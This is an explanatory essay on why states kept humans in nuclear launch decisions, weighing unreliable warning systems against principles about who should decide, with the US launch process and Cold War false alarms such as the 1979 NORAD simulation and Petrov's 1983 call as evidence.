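# Why humans kept control of nuclear launch: unreliable warning systems or a principle about who decides

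## How a nuclear launch is decided and where people take part

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and machines through which a state learns that it is under attack, decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, and passes the order to the crews who fire them. Seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that people will keep control of the weapons' use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). What such a promise covers depends on where people act in the process today. Former officers and official studies describe the American process in the most detail.

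The United States keeps its long-range nuclear weapons on missiles in underground silos, on submarines and on bombers. Only the president may order their use. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of this authority for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the written rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement.

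Military planners sum up what they want from the system in the phrase "always/never". *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that crews must always be able to carry out a president's order, whatever the conditions, and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Read literally, this rule does not prohibit a president from giving a valid order because of a false warning.

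### Four stages from warning to launch

The response to a missile attack has four stages. Detection is sensing missiles in flight. Assessment is judging whether the signals show a real attack and how large it is. Decision is choosing what to do about it, and execution is sending and carrying out the order. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, combines detection and assessment and so counts three phases. This section separates them because machines do nearly all of the detecting, while officers are responsible for the assessment.

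Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the system, laid out the launch sequence minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). The table follows his sequence for a case in which Russia has fired land-based missiles at the United States.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to warning centres | Detection |
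| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America | Assessment |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach | Assessment |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options | Assessment, decision |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm an attack and computers update the likely targets | Detection, assessment |
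| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Decision |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity; the Pentagon transmits it | Decision, execution |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals | Execution |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos | Execution |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

Machines have handled detection since before intercontinental missiles existed. In the early 1950s the United States began building SAGE, a network of 24 centres whose computers sorted radar data on incoming Soviet bombers and directed aircraft and missiles against them. Its stated purpose, quoted in Sankaran's *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019), was to supplement "the fallible, comparatively slow-reacting mind and hand of man". SAGE closed once Soviet missiles could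 destroy its centres. Its successors are infrared satellites and a chain of large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. Nobody proposes to return this work to human lookouts, so the dispute about human control concerns the other three stages.

To assess a possible attack, the American warning system first compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls this "dual phenomenology", the official term. A fault or natural event that misleads one kind of sensor is unlikely to mislead the other at the same moment. The warning teams at Strategic Command and NORAD (the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command) then ask whether other intelligence fits the sensor data and whether the country is already in a crisis with the supposed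 attacker. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that more senior people normally join at each step as an alert escalates, though in a massive surprise attack the officers would probably bring in the president at once.

These people may have little time to exercise judgment. The first confidence report is due about three minutes after the satellites detect a launch, and on Blair's schedule the president hears his first briefing just before the radars can confirm anything. The radars are the main safeguard against error, but by the time they report, the president is already considering a response, and he could order a launch without waiting for them. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, thought that such a system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". This slightly overstates the problem, since the teams may report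 no confidence at all and officers have disbelieved their screens, but the system does tend to push the decision-maker toward accepting the warning.

Whether an attack is under way is a question of fact, but even certainty that missiles are coming does not settle how to respond, which the president has to choose. An aide who is always near him carries a case with a book of prepared strike options, which one former military aide compared to a diner's breakfast menu. The president may pick from it, ask for a new plan if time allows, or do nothing until the warheads land. Senior advisers may be on the line, but according to Blair they only listen unless the president asks for their views.

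Many people help carry out a launch order, but they have little discretion. The order is a coded message of about 150 characters. The crews compare its codes with codes in their own safes and launch if the two match. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 silo missiles, and any two crews can fire the missiles by turning their keys, even if the other six officers refuse. Submarines need about 15 minutes to launch after the order, and nobody can recall a missile once it has left. The crews can verify that the order is genuine but not that the warning behind it was true. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

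### How long the president has

A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. All four stages have to fit within that time if the United States is to launch its reply before the attack lands.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Blair's schedule gives about seven minutes, analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, says two or three at best. The estimates differ largely because analysts allot different amounts of time to confirming the attack and firing the missiles, which changes how much is left for the president to think. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, starts with the launch procedures, which he estimates take two minutes for land-based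 missiles and twelve for submarines. That leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together.

An attack from a nearby submarine would leave even less time. On Blair's timetable, the president finishes deliberating at minute 17, and by then a submarine's missiles could already have landed. Officers would have to shorten the whole sequence, or the president would have to respond after the first explosions.

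These figures describe the worst case, which the United States designed its system around. Chambers and colleagues point out that a nuclear decision might also come during a conventional war, with hours or days to think. The president may also order a nuclear strike before anyone has attacked with nuclear weapons, and then there may be no incoming missile to limit the time for a decision. Arguments for human control based on short decision times or unreliable sensors apply less to such cases than to a sudden alert.

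### Two kinds of error, and whether to wait

A warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack that is not happening, or it can miss a real one. Missed attacks get less attention, but they are possible. Blair thinks that stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

The harm from a false alarm or a missed attack depends on when the country plans to reply. Launch on warning means firing back after sensors detect the missiles but before they land. American officials often prefer the term "launch under attack" for much the same thing. The alternative is to wait for impact, or "ride out" the attack, and reply with whatever survives. A country that waits learns that an alarm was false when nothing lands, but one that launches on warning can start a war in response to the same alarm. A missed attack matters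 most to a country that counts on launching on warning, since it loses the weapons it planned to fire before impact.

The argument for being able to launch on warning is that an enemy knows where the silos are, and a large attack might destroy the missiles in them or cut the president off from his forces before he could respond. An enemy who expects to face those missiles anyway has less to gain by striking first. The argument for waiting is that submarines at sea and bombers already in the air would probably survive, so the country could respond later with better information. American policy reflects both views. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that the Biden administration stated in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack, yet the option remains and the silo missiles stay ready to fire within minutes. The end of the Cold War did not change that readiness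 (National Security Archive, 2019). Chambers and colleagues considered giving up prompt launch to relieve the time pressure but advised against it, because enemies and allies would notice that the option had gone.

Blair feared that having the option would put pressure on the president to use it. A president under alert, he wrote, could become "like a conductor on a runaway train" and order retaliation for an attack that was not happening. The president is formally free to wait, and the United States has forces that make waiting possible, so the danger Blair describes comes from the hurry and from what briefers lead the president to expect. Because waiting is possible, the need for a nearly faultless warning system is also partly a result of choice, since a country that had firmly decided to ride out any attack could accept a much less reliable system.

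### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role come from debates about autonomous weapons. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without their approval, "on the loop" if they supervise a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it, and "out of the loop" if the system acts with no one in a position to intervene. The American procedure puts people in the loop at several points. Warning officers judge whether an attack is under way, the president decides whether to launch, and launch crews verify the order.

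Automatic retaliation and advance delegation are easy to confuse because both depart from this procedure by allowing a launch that the president has not ordered at the time. Automatic retaliation is a launch triggered by sensor readings, with no human decision at the time. Advance delegation is permission, given beforehand, for lower commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, such as an attack that has cut them off from the president. Under advance delegation, a person still has to assess the situation and decide, though not the person the public would expect. In 1959, for example, President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if there was no time or no means to reach him.

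A person can also be in the loop but contribute very little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects it to be strongest in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is unclear. Shanahan, a retired American general, is less worried about a machine with launch authority, which he thinks governments can recognise and forbid fairly easily, than about artificial intelligence in the intelligence and warning systems that inform the president. Leaders might not even know it was there. Dumbacher likewise thinks machine learning is most likely to enter the nuclear system through early warning, planning and the merging of intelligence data. A government could use it in all three and still truthfully say that a human decides.

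Officials can support the rule that a person must approve a launch for quite different reasons. Some may want a human check because warning systems have failed before, and they would need it less if machines came to assess an attack more accurately than officers do. Others may believe that the decision belongs to a human being, or to an elected president, however good the machine. A ruler may simply not want to share power with anything. While warning systems remain fallible, all of them will sign the same statement. Whether they would still sign it if the machines became reliable depends on their reasons.

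## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

Finding out why officials kept people in launch decisions requires stating each explanation precisely enough that the historical record could contradict it.

### The reliability explanation

The reliability explanation is that states kept people in launch decisions because sensors and computers made errors too dangerous to act on unchecked. It has three premises:

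1. Warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening.
2. A launch in response to such a report would be a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
3. People who check the reports catch enough of the errors to justify the time they take and the mistakes they add.

A state that wants to avoid catastrophe will therefore keep people between the warning and the launch. This argument explains the history only if officials also believed its premises and acted on them.

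Few people would dispute that machines err or that a mistaken launch would be a catastrophe, so the argument depends mostly on how well people catch errors. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that a person can weigh the wider context, while rule-based software can apply only the rules its designers gave it and often performs poorly in unfamiliar situations. Software that learns from examples has a different problem, because there are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack for it to learn from.

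Horowitz and his co-authors also describe evidence against the premise. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars, and army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In flight-simulator experiments, people who had very good but imperfect automation tended to miss problems it did not flag. A person who approves whatever the screen shows adds delay and catches no errors. An official who knew this and cared only about reliability would have had to retrain the crews or stop relying on them.

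Officials may also have misjudged how reliable the machines were. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better, and lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after a mistake. Officials with the same tendency might keep people in charge long after machines had become more reliable. Their choice would rest on a mistaken belief about reliability, which enough evidence could in theory correct, though to an outsider it would look like a principle.

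### Three versions of the principle explanation

The principle explanation is that states kept humans in control of nuclear launch because they believe a person, or a particular office-holder, ought to decide, however good the machine is. The principle has three versions, which prohibit different things.

The weakest version of the principle is that some person must decide to launch, whether a president, a general or a duty officer. A stricter version is that the lawful political leader must decide, which excludes both machines and generals who act without the leader. A third version is that someone must be answerable, meaning that others can hold a person responsible after a launch. Whether any of these is a good principle is a moral question. The historical explanation requires only that states held one of them and acted on it.

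Advance delegation shows how the versions of the principle differ. The commander who launches is a person, and he is answerable as long as others know who gave the instructions and who carried them out. Whether the lawful leader has decided depends on whether permission given in advance counts as a decision. American policy in the mid-1950s treated it as one. The passage that Wellerstein (2020) reproduces from *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* leaves it to the president whether to use nuclear weapons and whether to authorise any use in advance.

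However, a president could also decide in advance to switch on an automatic system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, points out that such systems do not completely remove human choice, since people have to design them, activate them and perhaps refrain from overriding them. If activating the system counts as deciding, then automatic retaliation satisfies all three versions and the principle prohibits nothing. To rule anything out, the principle must require a person to judge the particular attack when it happens.

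When President Eisenhower approved the instructions in 1959, he insisted that a commander must know for a fact that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). That requirement fits the principle that a person must decide, but it also fits the reliability explanation, since Eisenhower may have wanted only to prevent a mistake.

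### Acting on consequences and acting on roles

The two explanations reflect a wider distinction in political science. In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, March and Olsen (1998) describe two ways of explaining what people and states do. Under a "logic of expected consequences", people choose the alternative whose likely results best serve their aims. Under a "logic of appropriateness", they follow rules about what someone in their position ought to do in a given kind of situation. Olsen and March (2004) write in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow such rules because they see them as "natural, rightful, expected, and legitimate".

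According to the reliability explanation, people weigh consequences and keep a human check because a launch without one would probably turn out worse. According to the principle explanation, people follow their roles, and a president keeps the decision because deciding on nuclear war is part of being president.

The match is not perfect, because officials might want someone to be answerable on the grounds that people who expect blame take more care, which makes the demand partly an argument about avoiding errors. Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, objects more generally that the two logics overlap a great deal, and questions how useful they are in analysis. The objection is fair, but the question about nuclear launch needs only one difference between them, which is that better machines weaken the case for the rule if it rests on expected results but not if it rests on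 a role.

March and Olsen accept that most actions involve some of each logic, and they suggest several ways the two may combine. In one, people follow the logic whose implications are clearer. Nobody has experience of a large nuclear war, so its consequences are hard to compare, whereas the president's place in the chain of command is clear. If March and Olsen are right, leaders in a crisis may rely on their role more than their planners expect.

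The reasons may also change over time. People often adopt an arrangement because it is useful, come to treat it as a rule, and pass the rule on to successors who never made the original calculation. States could have adopted human control because radars were unreliable and kept it as a matter of principle. An official's statement from 1960 is therefore poor evidence of what officials think now, and vice versa.

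### The counterfactual test

The simplest way to tell the explanations apart is to ask whether officials would have let machines launch nuclear weapons if they had believed the machines were accurate, with the same leaders, weapons and time pressure. If they would have, the reliability explanation is right. If they would have kept people in control anyway, something else was enough to sustain the policy, which might be a principle or one of the rival explanations below.

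Historians can't rerun the Cold War, so they have to look for cases that come close to the test. They can check whether officials handed over tasks that machines already did well, and what officials planned for situations that leave little doubt about an attack, such as when warheads have already exploded. Decisions about whether to give other people launch authority also show whether officials objected to machines in particular or to anyone but the leader deciding.

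The test can mislead when officials had more than one reason for the rule. Suppose they distrusted the computers and also believed that a president must decide, and either conviction would have been enough on its own. They would then have kept the rule if the computers had been trustworthy, or if they had lacked the principle, even though both convictions were real reasons for it. Finding that trustworthy computers would not have changed the rule therefore shows that distrust of machines was not necessary, but leaves open whether it played a part.

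It is also possible that both convictions were needed to outweigh the military advantage of a faster launch. In that case, removing either one would have ended the rule.

In his Nobel Prize speech, Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent much of his career on nuclear strategy, said there may be "more than enough reasons" to explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea. But he did not recall Americans caring much about protecting a tradition of non-use. Such a tradition could hardly have been the reason in Korea, although the decision there helped to create one.

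Researchers who study why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 have faced the same problem. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of that work, describes a "rationalist" explanation based on fear of retaliation and a "normative" one based on moral limits, and notes that many studies use survey experiments to test one against the other. A well-known example, *Atomic Aversion*, surveyed Americans and found only a weak aversion to nuclear use. Attitudes depended largely on whether the weapons would be militarily useful, so the supposed taboo was mostly a judgment about consequences. This is a reason for caution about the principle explanation, but a weak one, because the survey put a hypothetical question to members of the public, not to the officials who designed the command system.

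### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Officials' public explanations for keeping people in charge are imperfect evidence, because officials choose their reasons partly to suit the audience. A government that doubts its own radars has reason not to say so where an enemy can hear, and a ruler who enjoys having the decision will find it more dignified to speak of responsibility. Private documents are better evidence, but even they can be hard to classify, because doubts about warning systems often support a rule that sounds like a principle about who decides, or vice versa.

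In January 1963, Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, told other officials that only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack. Taken alone, this is a statement of the principle that the lawful leader must decide. But according to the National Security Archive, McNamara's reason was that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He was worried about human error. A president could make the same mistake, so McNamara must have thought that the president would be better informed or more cautious.

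In March 1964, fourteen months after his 1963 remark, he recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions giving commanders advance authority, which were much the same as Eisenhower's. Either he had changed his mind or he thought the risk worth taking in an emergency. Either way, the remark was a poor guide to what he would do.

A state's sacrifices are better evidence of its values than its statements. If it accepts a slower or less certain response to keep a person in the process, it must value that person's role, and the speed or certainty it gives up shows roughly how much.

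### Two rival explanations

The leaders'-interest explanation is that rulers keep the decision because they will not give up power, whatever they think of machines or principles. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, makes the case for it. The commentary accepts that automation faces technical and legal obstacles, including the ease with which an enemy might feed a machine false data and an American law that calls for a human in the loop. But technology and laws can change, while the commentary treats the politics as permanent. It argues that leaders who would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court judge would hardly let one choose nuclear war. On this view, Presidents Biden and Xi found it easy to agree in 2024 that AI should never have launch authority because neither would have considered the idea anyway.

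Elected leaders would face a public outcry if they proposed automating nuclear launch, and only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up important decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch.

The part about elected leaders leaves the voters' reasons unexplained. If a president rejects automation because voters would punish him, the voters may object because they distrust machines or because they hold a principle about who should decide. The part about authoritarian leaders is more convincing, but it does not show that they will always prefer people to machines. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep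 control. A ruler who cares mainly about power wants to make the decision himself, and he may well prefer an obedient machine to officers who could refuse his orders.

To distinguish leaders' interest from principle, we can ask whether a ruler would turn down a machine that took no power from him, such as one that launched only after his death. If a state refuses such a system, leaders' interest in keeping power cannot explain the refusal. The ordinary counterfactual test, whether he would turn down a perfect machine, cannot separate the two explanations because he would turn it down under either one.

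Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders raise a similar issue. The authority they gave was "effective only until it is possible" to communicate with the president or his successor, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). Eisenhower gave up no control by covering cases where the president was dead or out of reach. But the instructions also applied when a living president had too little time to decide, and in those cases he did give up some control. He tried to limit this by revising the wording himself, so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

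The other rival explanation is that survivable forces made speed unnecessary. A country whose weapons would survive an attack can retaliate afterward, so it gains little from a machine that launches faster. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that are confident they could retaliate to see few advantages in automation, and less secure ones to accept more risk. They contrast American officials, who worry mainly about false alarms, with Chinese officials, who fear a disarming strike and worry more about missing a real attack. This explains well why many states felt little temptation to automate, but it explains less well the choices of a state that felt vulnerable. Eisenhower's planners feared that a Soviet attack on Washington would kill the president before he could respond, so they gave authority to commanders. The survivable-forces explanation doesn't account for their choosing people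 over machines.

### What each explanation predicts about the past

The explanations lead to different expectations about when human control began, what officials did after false alarms, whether they let other people launch, and how they treated retaliation once nuclear explosions had confirmed an attack. The table lists these expectations.

| Explanation | Start of human control | After false alarms | Human delegates | Retaliation after confirmed explosions |
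|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Rules requiring a person appear once machines could trigger a launch, and tighten after failures | Officials fix the system and rely less on people as it improves | Allowed if they can judge an attack well, restricted if they might misread one | Little objection to an automatic reply |
| Principle: some person must decide | Before any machine fails | People stay even after the repairs | Allowed | A person must still decide |
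| Principle: the lawful leader must decide | Early, and aimed at generals too | The leader still decides after the repairs | Refused, or allowed only with the leader's permission | The leader or a lawful successor must decide |
| Principle: someone must be answerable | Early, with clear orders and records | Officials ask who was responsible, and people stay | Allowed under written orders | An answerable person must decide |
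| Leaders' interest | As soon as rulers understand the weapon's power | Rulers accept better information and keep the decision | Refused while the ruler can decide, tolerated if he is dead or cut off | Little objection to an automatic reply after the ruler's death |
| Survivable forces | Firmer once forces can outlast an attack | The state relies more on waiting | Less needed as forces become safer | A person decides, because there is time |

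The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when a state is deciding whether to retaliate after confirmed nuclear explosions. Explosions remove most of the doubt about whether an attack is happening, and so most of the reason to distrust an automated system. "Confirmed" has to mean many explosions in the pattern of an attack, because a single one could be the kind of accident McNamara feared. If a state still insisted on a human decision after such an attack, unreliable warning would be a poor explanation.

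False alarms are of limited use in telling the two explanations apart, because under both, officials would repair a faulty computer. The explanations differ over whether officials came to think people less necessary once the repairs had worked, and there is usually less written evidence about that than about the alarm itself. Delegation to commanders is also ambiguous. A state that lets generals but not machines decide on a launch may believe that a person must decide, or that generals are better at recognising an attack.

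The timing of human control is easier to check, at least for the United States. When the first atomic bombs fell, no rule required the president to decide on their use. The secretary of war approved the plan for the strikes, and a 1943 agreement required Britain's assent before the United States could use the weapon against anyone else, as The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* points out. That changed on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had reported that another bomb would be ready later that month. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, replied that it should not be released on Japan "without express authority from the President".

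Truman took control of atomic weapons years before the United States had computers that could warn of an attack, so unreliable warning machines cannot have been the original reason for presidential control. His reason does not fit the principle explanation neatly either, because he was trying to prevent a result he dreaded. According to his commerce secretary's diary, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Presidency Took Control of America's Nuclear Arsenal*, he found the idea of killing "another 100,000 people" too horrible. An American Institute of Physics account of the historian Alex Wellerstein's research also attributes Truman's insistence on presidential control to a deep aversion to using atomic weapons, and says his insistence set precedents for later policy.

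A general rule took longer. Almost three years after Hiroshima, the government still had no clear policy on using the bomb. A book extract published by CrimeReads suggests that Truman may have avoided the subject because he did not want to think about using it again. A written rule came later in 1948. This resembles the pattern March and Olsen describe, in which people first do something for its results and it gradually becomes a duty of their office.

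The early date supports the lawful-leader version and the explanation based on leaders' interest, and it counts against reliability as an account of how presidential control began. It is much weaker evidence about machines, because in 1945 only an aircrew could deliver an atomic bomb. Truman's order took the decision away from generals, and nobody had to consider whether a computer might make it.

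## The false alarms and what officials did about them

Humans controlled nuclear weapons before warning systems existed, but false alarms from those systems soon gave officials reasons to keep that control. From 1960 onward, the systems repeatedly indicated attacks that were not happening. Five of these false alarms are the best known.

| Date | Cause | How long it lasted | Who judged it false, and why |
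|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon | Exact time unclear | NORAD officers, reportedly in part because the Soviet leader was in New York |
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays | Six to eight minutes | American duty officers, because satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false numbers into NORAD's messages | About half an hour | American duty officers, because the sensors showed nothing and the displays made no sense |
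| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches | Minutes | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, because the attack was too small and he distrusted the system |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket | Minutes | Russian officers, because the rocket was flying away from Russia |

The Greenland radar, at Thule, was part of a new chain built to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. Accounts differ on how much alarm its false warning caused. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says only that officers quickly understood the warning to be false. According to a story historians often repeat, one reason for doubt was something the radar could not take into account: Nikita Khrushchev was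 at the United Nations that week, and the Soviet Union seemed unlikely to bomb the United States while its leader was there.

### How often the system raised an alarm

The records are fullest for 1979 and 1980, because Congress investigated the alarms of those years and the government later declassified much of the correspondence. At the time, American officers handled a possible attack through three levels of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the main command posts compared what they saw. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and let commanders protect their forces, for example by preparing aircraft for takeoff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

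*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that officers held 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, almost seven a day. They held another 147 about signals that might have indicated a threat to North America. Four times they went on to a threat assessment conference, but nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

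The infrared satellites that detect rocket engines also pick up other things on the ground and in the atmosphere that look similar. Engineers could have made the satellites less sensitive, but that would have risked missing a real launch, so they chose to have too many warnings and let people sort them out. Most of the routine work on false alarms came from this choice, which made human checking part of the design long before any of the famous failures. NORAD estimated that computers and communications equipment also produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these errors before June 1980.

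A real object, not a broken machine, set off at least one of the four threat assessment conferences. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon tracked a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine missile about to land off the Oregon coast. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

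In March 1980, Soviet submarines fired four real missiles in a training exercise, and the possible path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the officers ended their conference call after five minutes, once they knew the missiles would land in Soviet territory. The other two conferences were about the simulated attack and the faulty chip.

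*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, lists five threat assessment conferences. Its total differs from the senators' because it includes a second failure of the chip on 6 June 1980. The senators' count is probably right, since a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers handled the second alarm without convening a threat assessment conference.

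### The simulated attack of November 1979

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and says engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Investigators spent four months on the problem but could not reproduce it. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, would not say whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

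Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained the incident to Carter in a top-secret memo, which Odom passed on to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, and within a minute their officers noticed that the two sets of data did not match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and detected none. Brown wrote that officers correctly judged the warning false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

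In the meantime ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, however, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a motive to reassure Carter.

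The warning nearly reached Carter. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, quoted by the National Security Archive, Odom woke Brzezinski to tell him that 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was sure that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. If Gates's account is accurate, the adviser closest to the president fully believed a false warning until other people checked it against other systems.

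The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident and wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no errors in such matters. American officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

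In the first failure, on 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Four minutes later, the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed nothing for the first twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

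The officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for disbelieving the warnings. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The officers concluded within minutes that the alarm was false, but the incident lasted half an hour, partly because of their own procedures. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference automatically set off protective measures, so an airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for takeoff. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

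On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and reproduced it. SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers had already added a program to catch the error, but it failed to do so. In later tests the chip did not fail, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence reporting this.

Brown was more worried in private than in public. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He wanted to be "brutally honest internally" and to attract as little publicity as possible. He also worried that people who had seen repeated false alarms might ignore a real one.

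### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet case depended much more on one person. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a satellite warning centre near Moscow when a system that *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) calls "newly installed" reported one American missile launch and then four more. Standard procedure required him to pass the alert to his superiors, but he told them instead that the system had malfunctioned.

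Petrov explained his decision in interviews after the Cold War. He had learned to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, so a strike with only five made no sense to him. The ground radars did not confirm the launches. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he thought had gone into service before it was ready. He admitted that he had never been certain.

Petrov's distrust of the new system clearly fits the reliability explanation. He doubted that the system was correct, and he did not claim that a machine had no right to start a war. If the system had already proved accurate over many years, he would have had one less reason to doubt the warning and might have passed it on.

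His judgment about the size of the attack could also have been wrong, since an enemy might have begun with a few missiles to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger strike. And he decided only what to report. Others above him would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch, so the evidence does not establish the common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war. Still, procedure required him to pass on such alerts, and the alarm stopped at his post because he did not follow it.

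In 1995 a false alarm reached Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. Scientists had launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights, and on Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message had not reached the radar operators. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase was designed to let him consult his commanders and authorise a launch. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and some doubt that anyone came close to considering a launch.

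The Russian radar correctly detected a rocket, just as the American system correctly detected Soviet missiles in March 1980. The Russian operators had not received a message from another ministry. Better sensors would reduce such mistakes only if someone connected them to that kind of information.

### What officials repaired

After the November 1979 false alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate centre where engineers could test software without touching the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had asked for separate test equipment before the incident but had not received the money. Brown told Carter that November that new rules on connecting test computers had made another such incident impossible.

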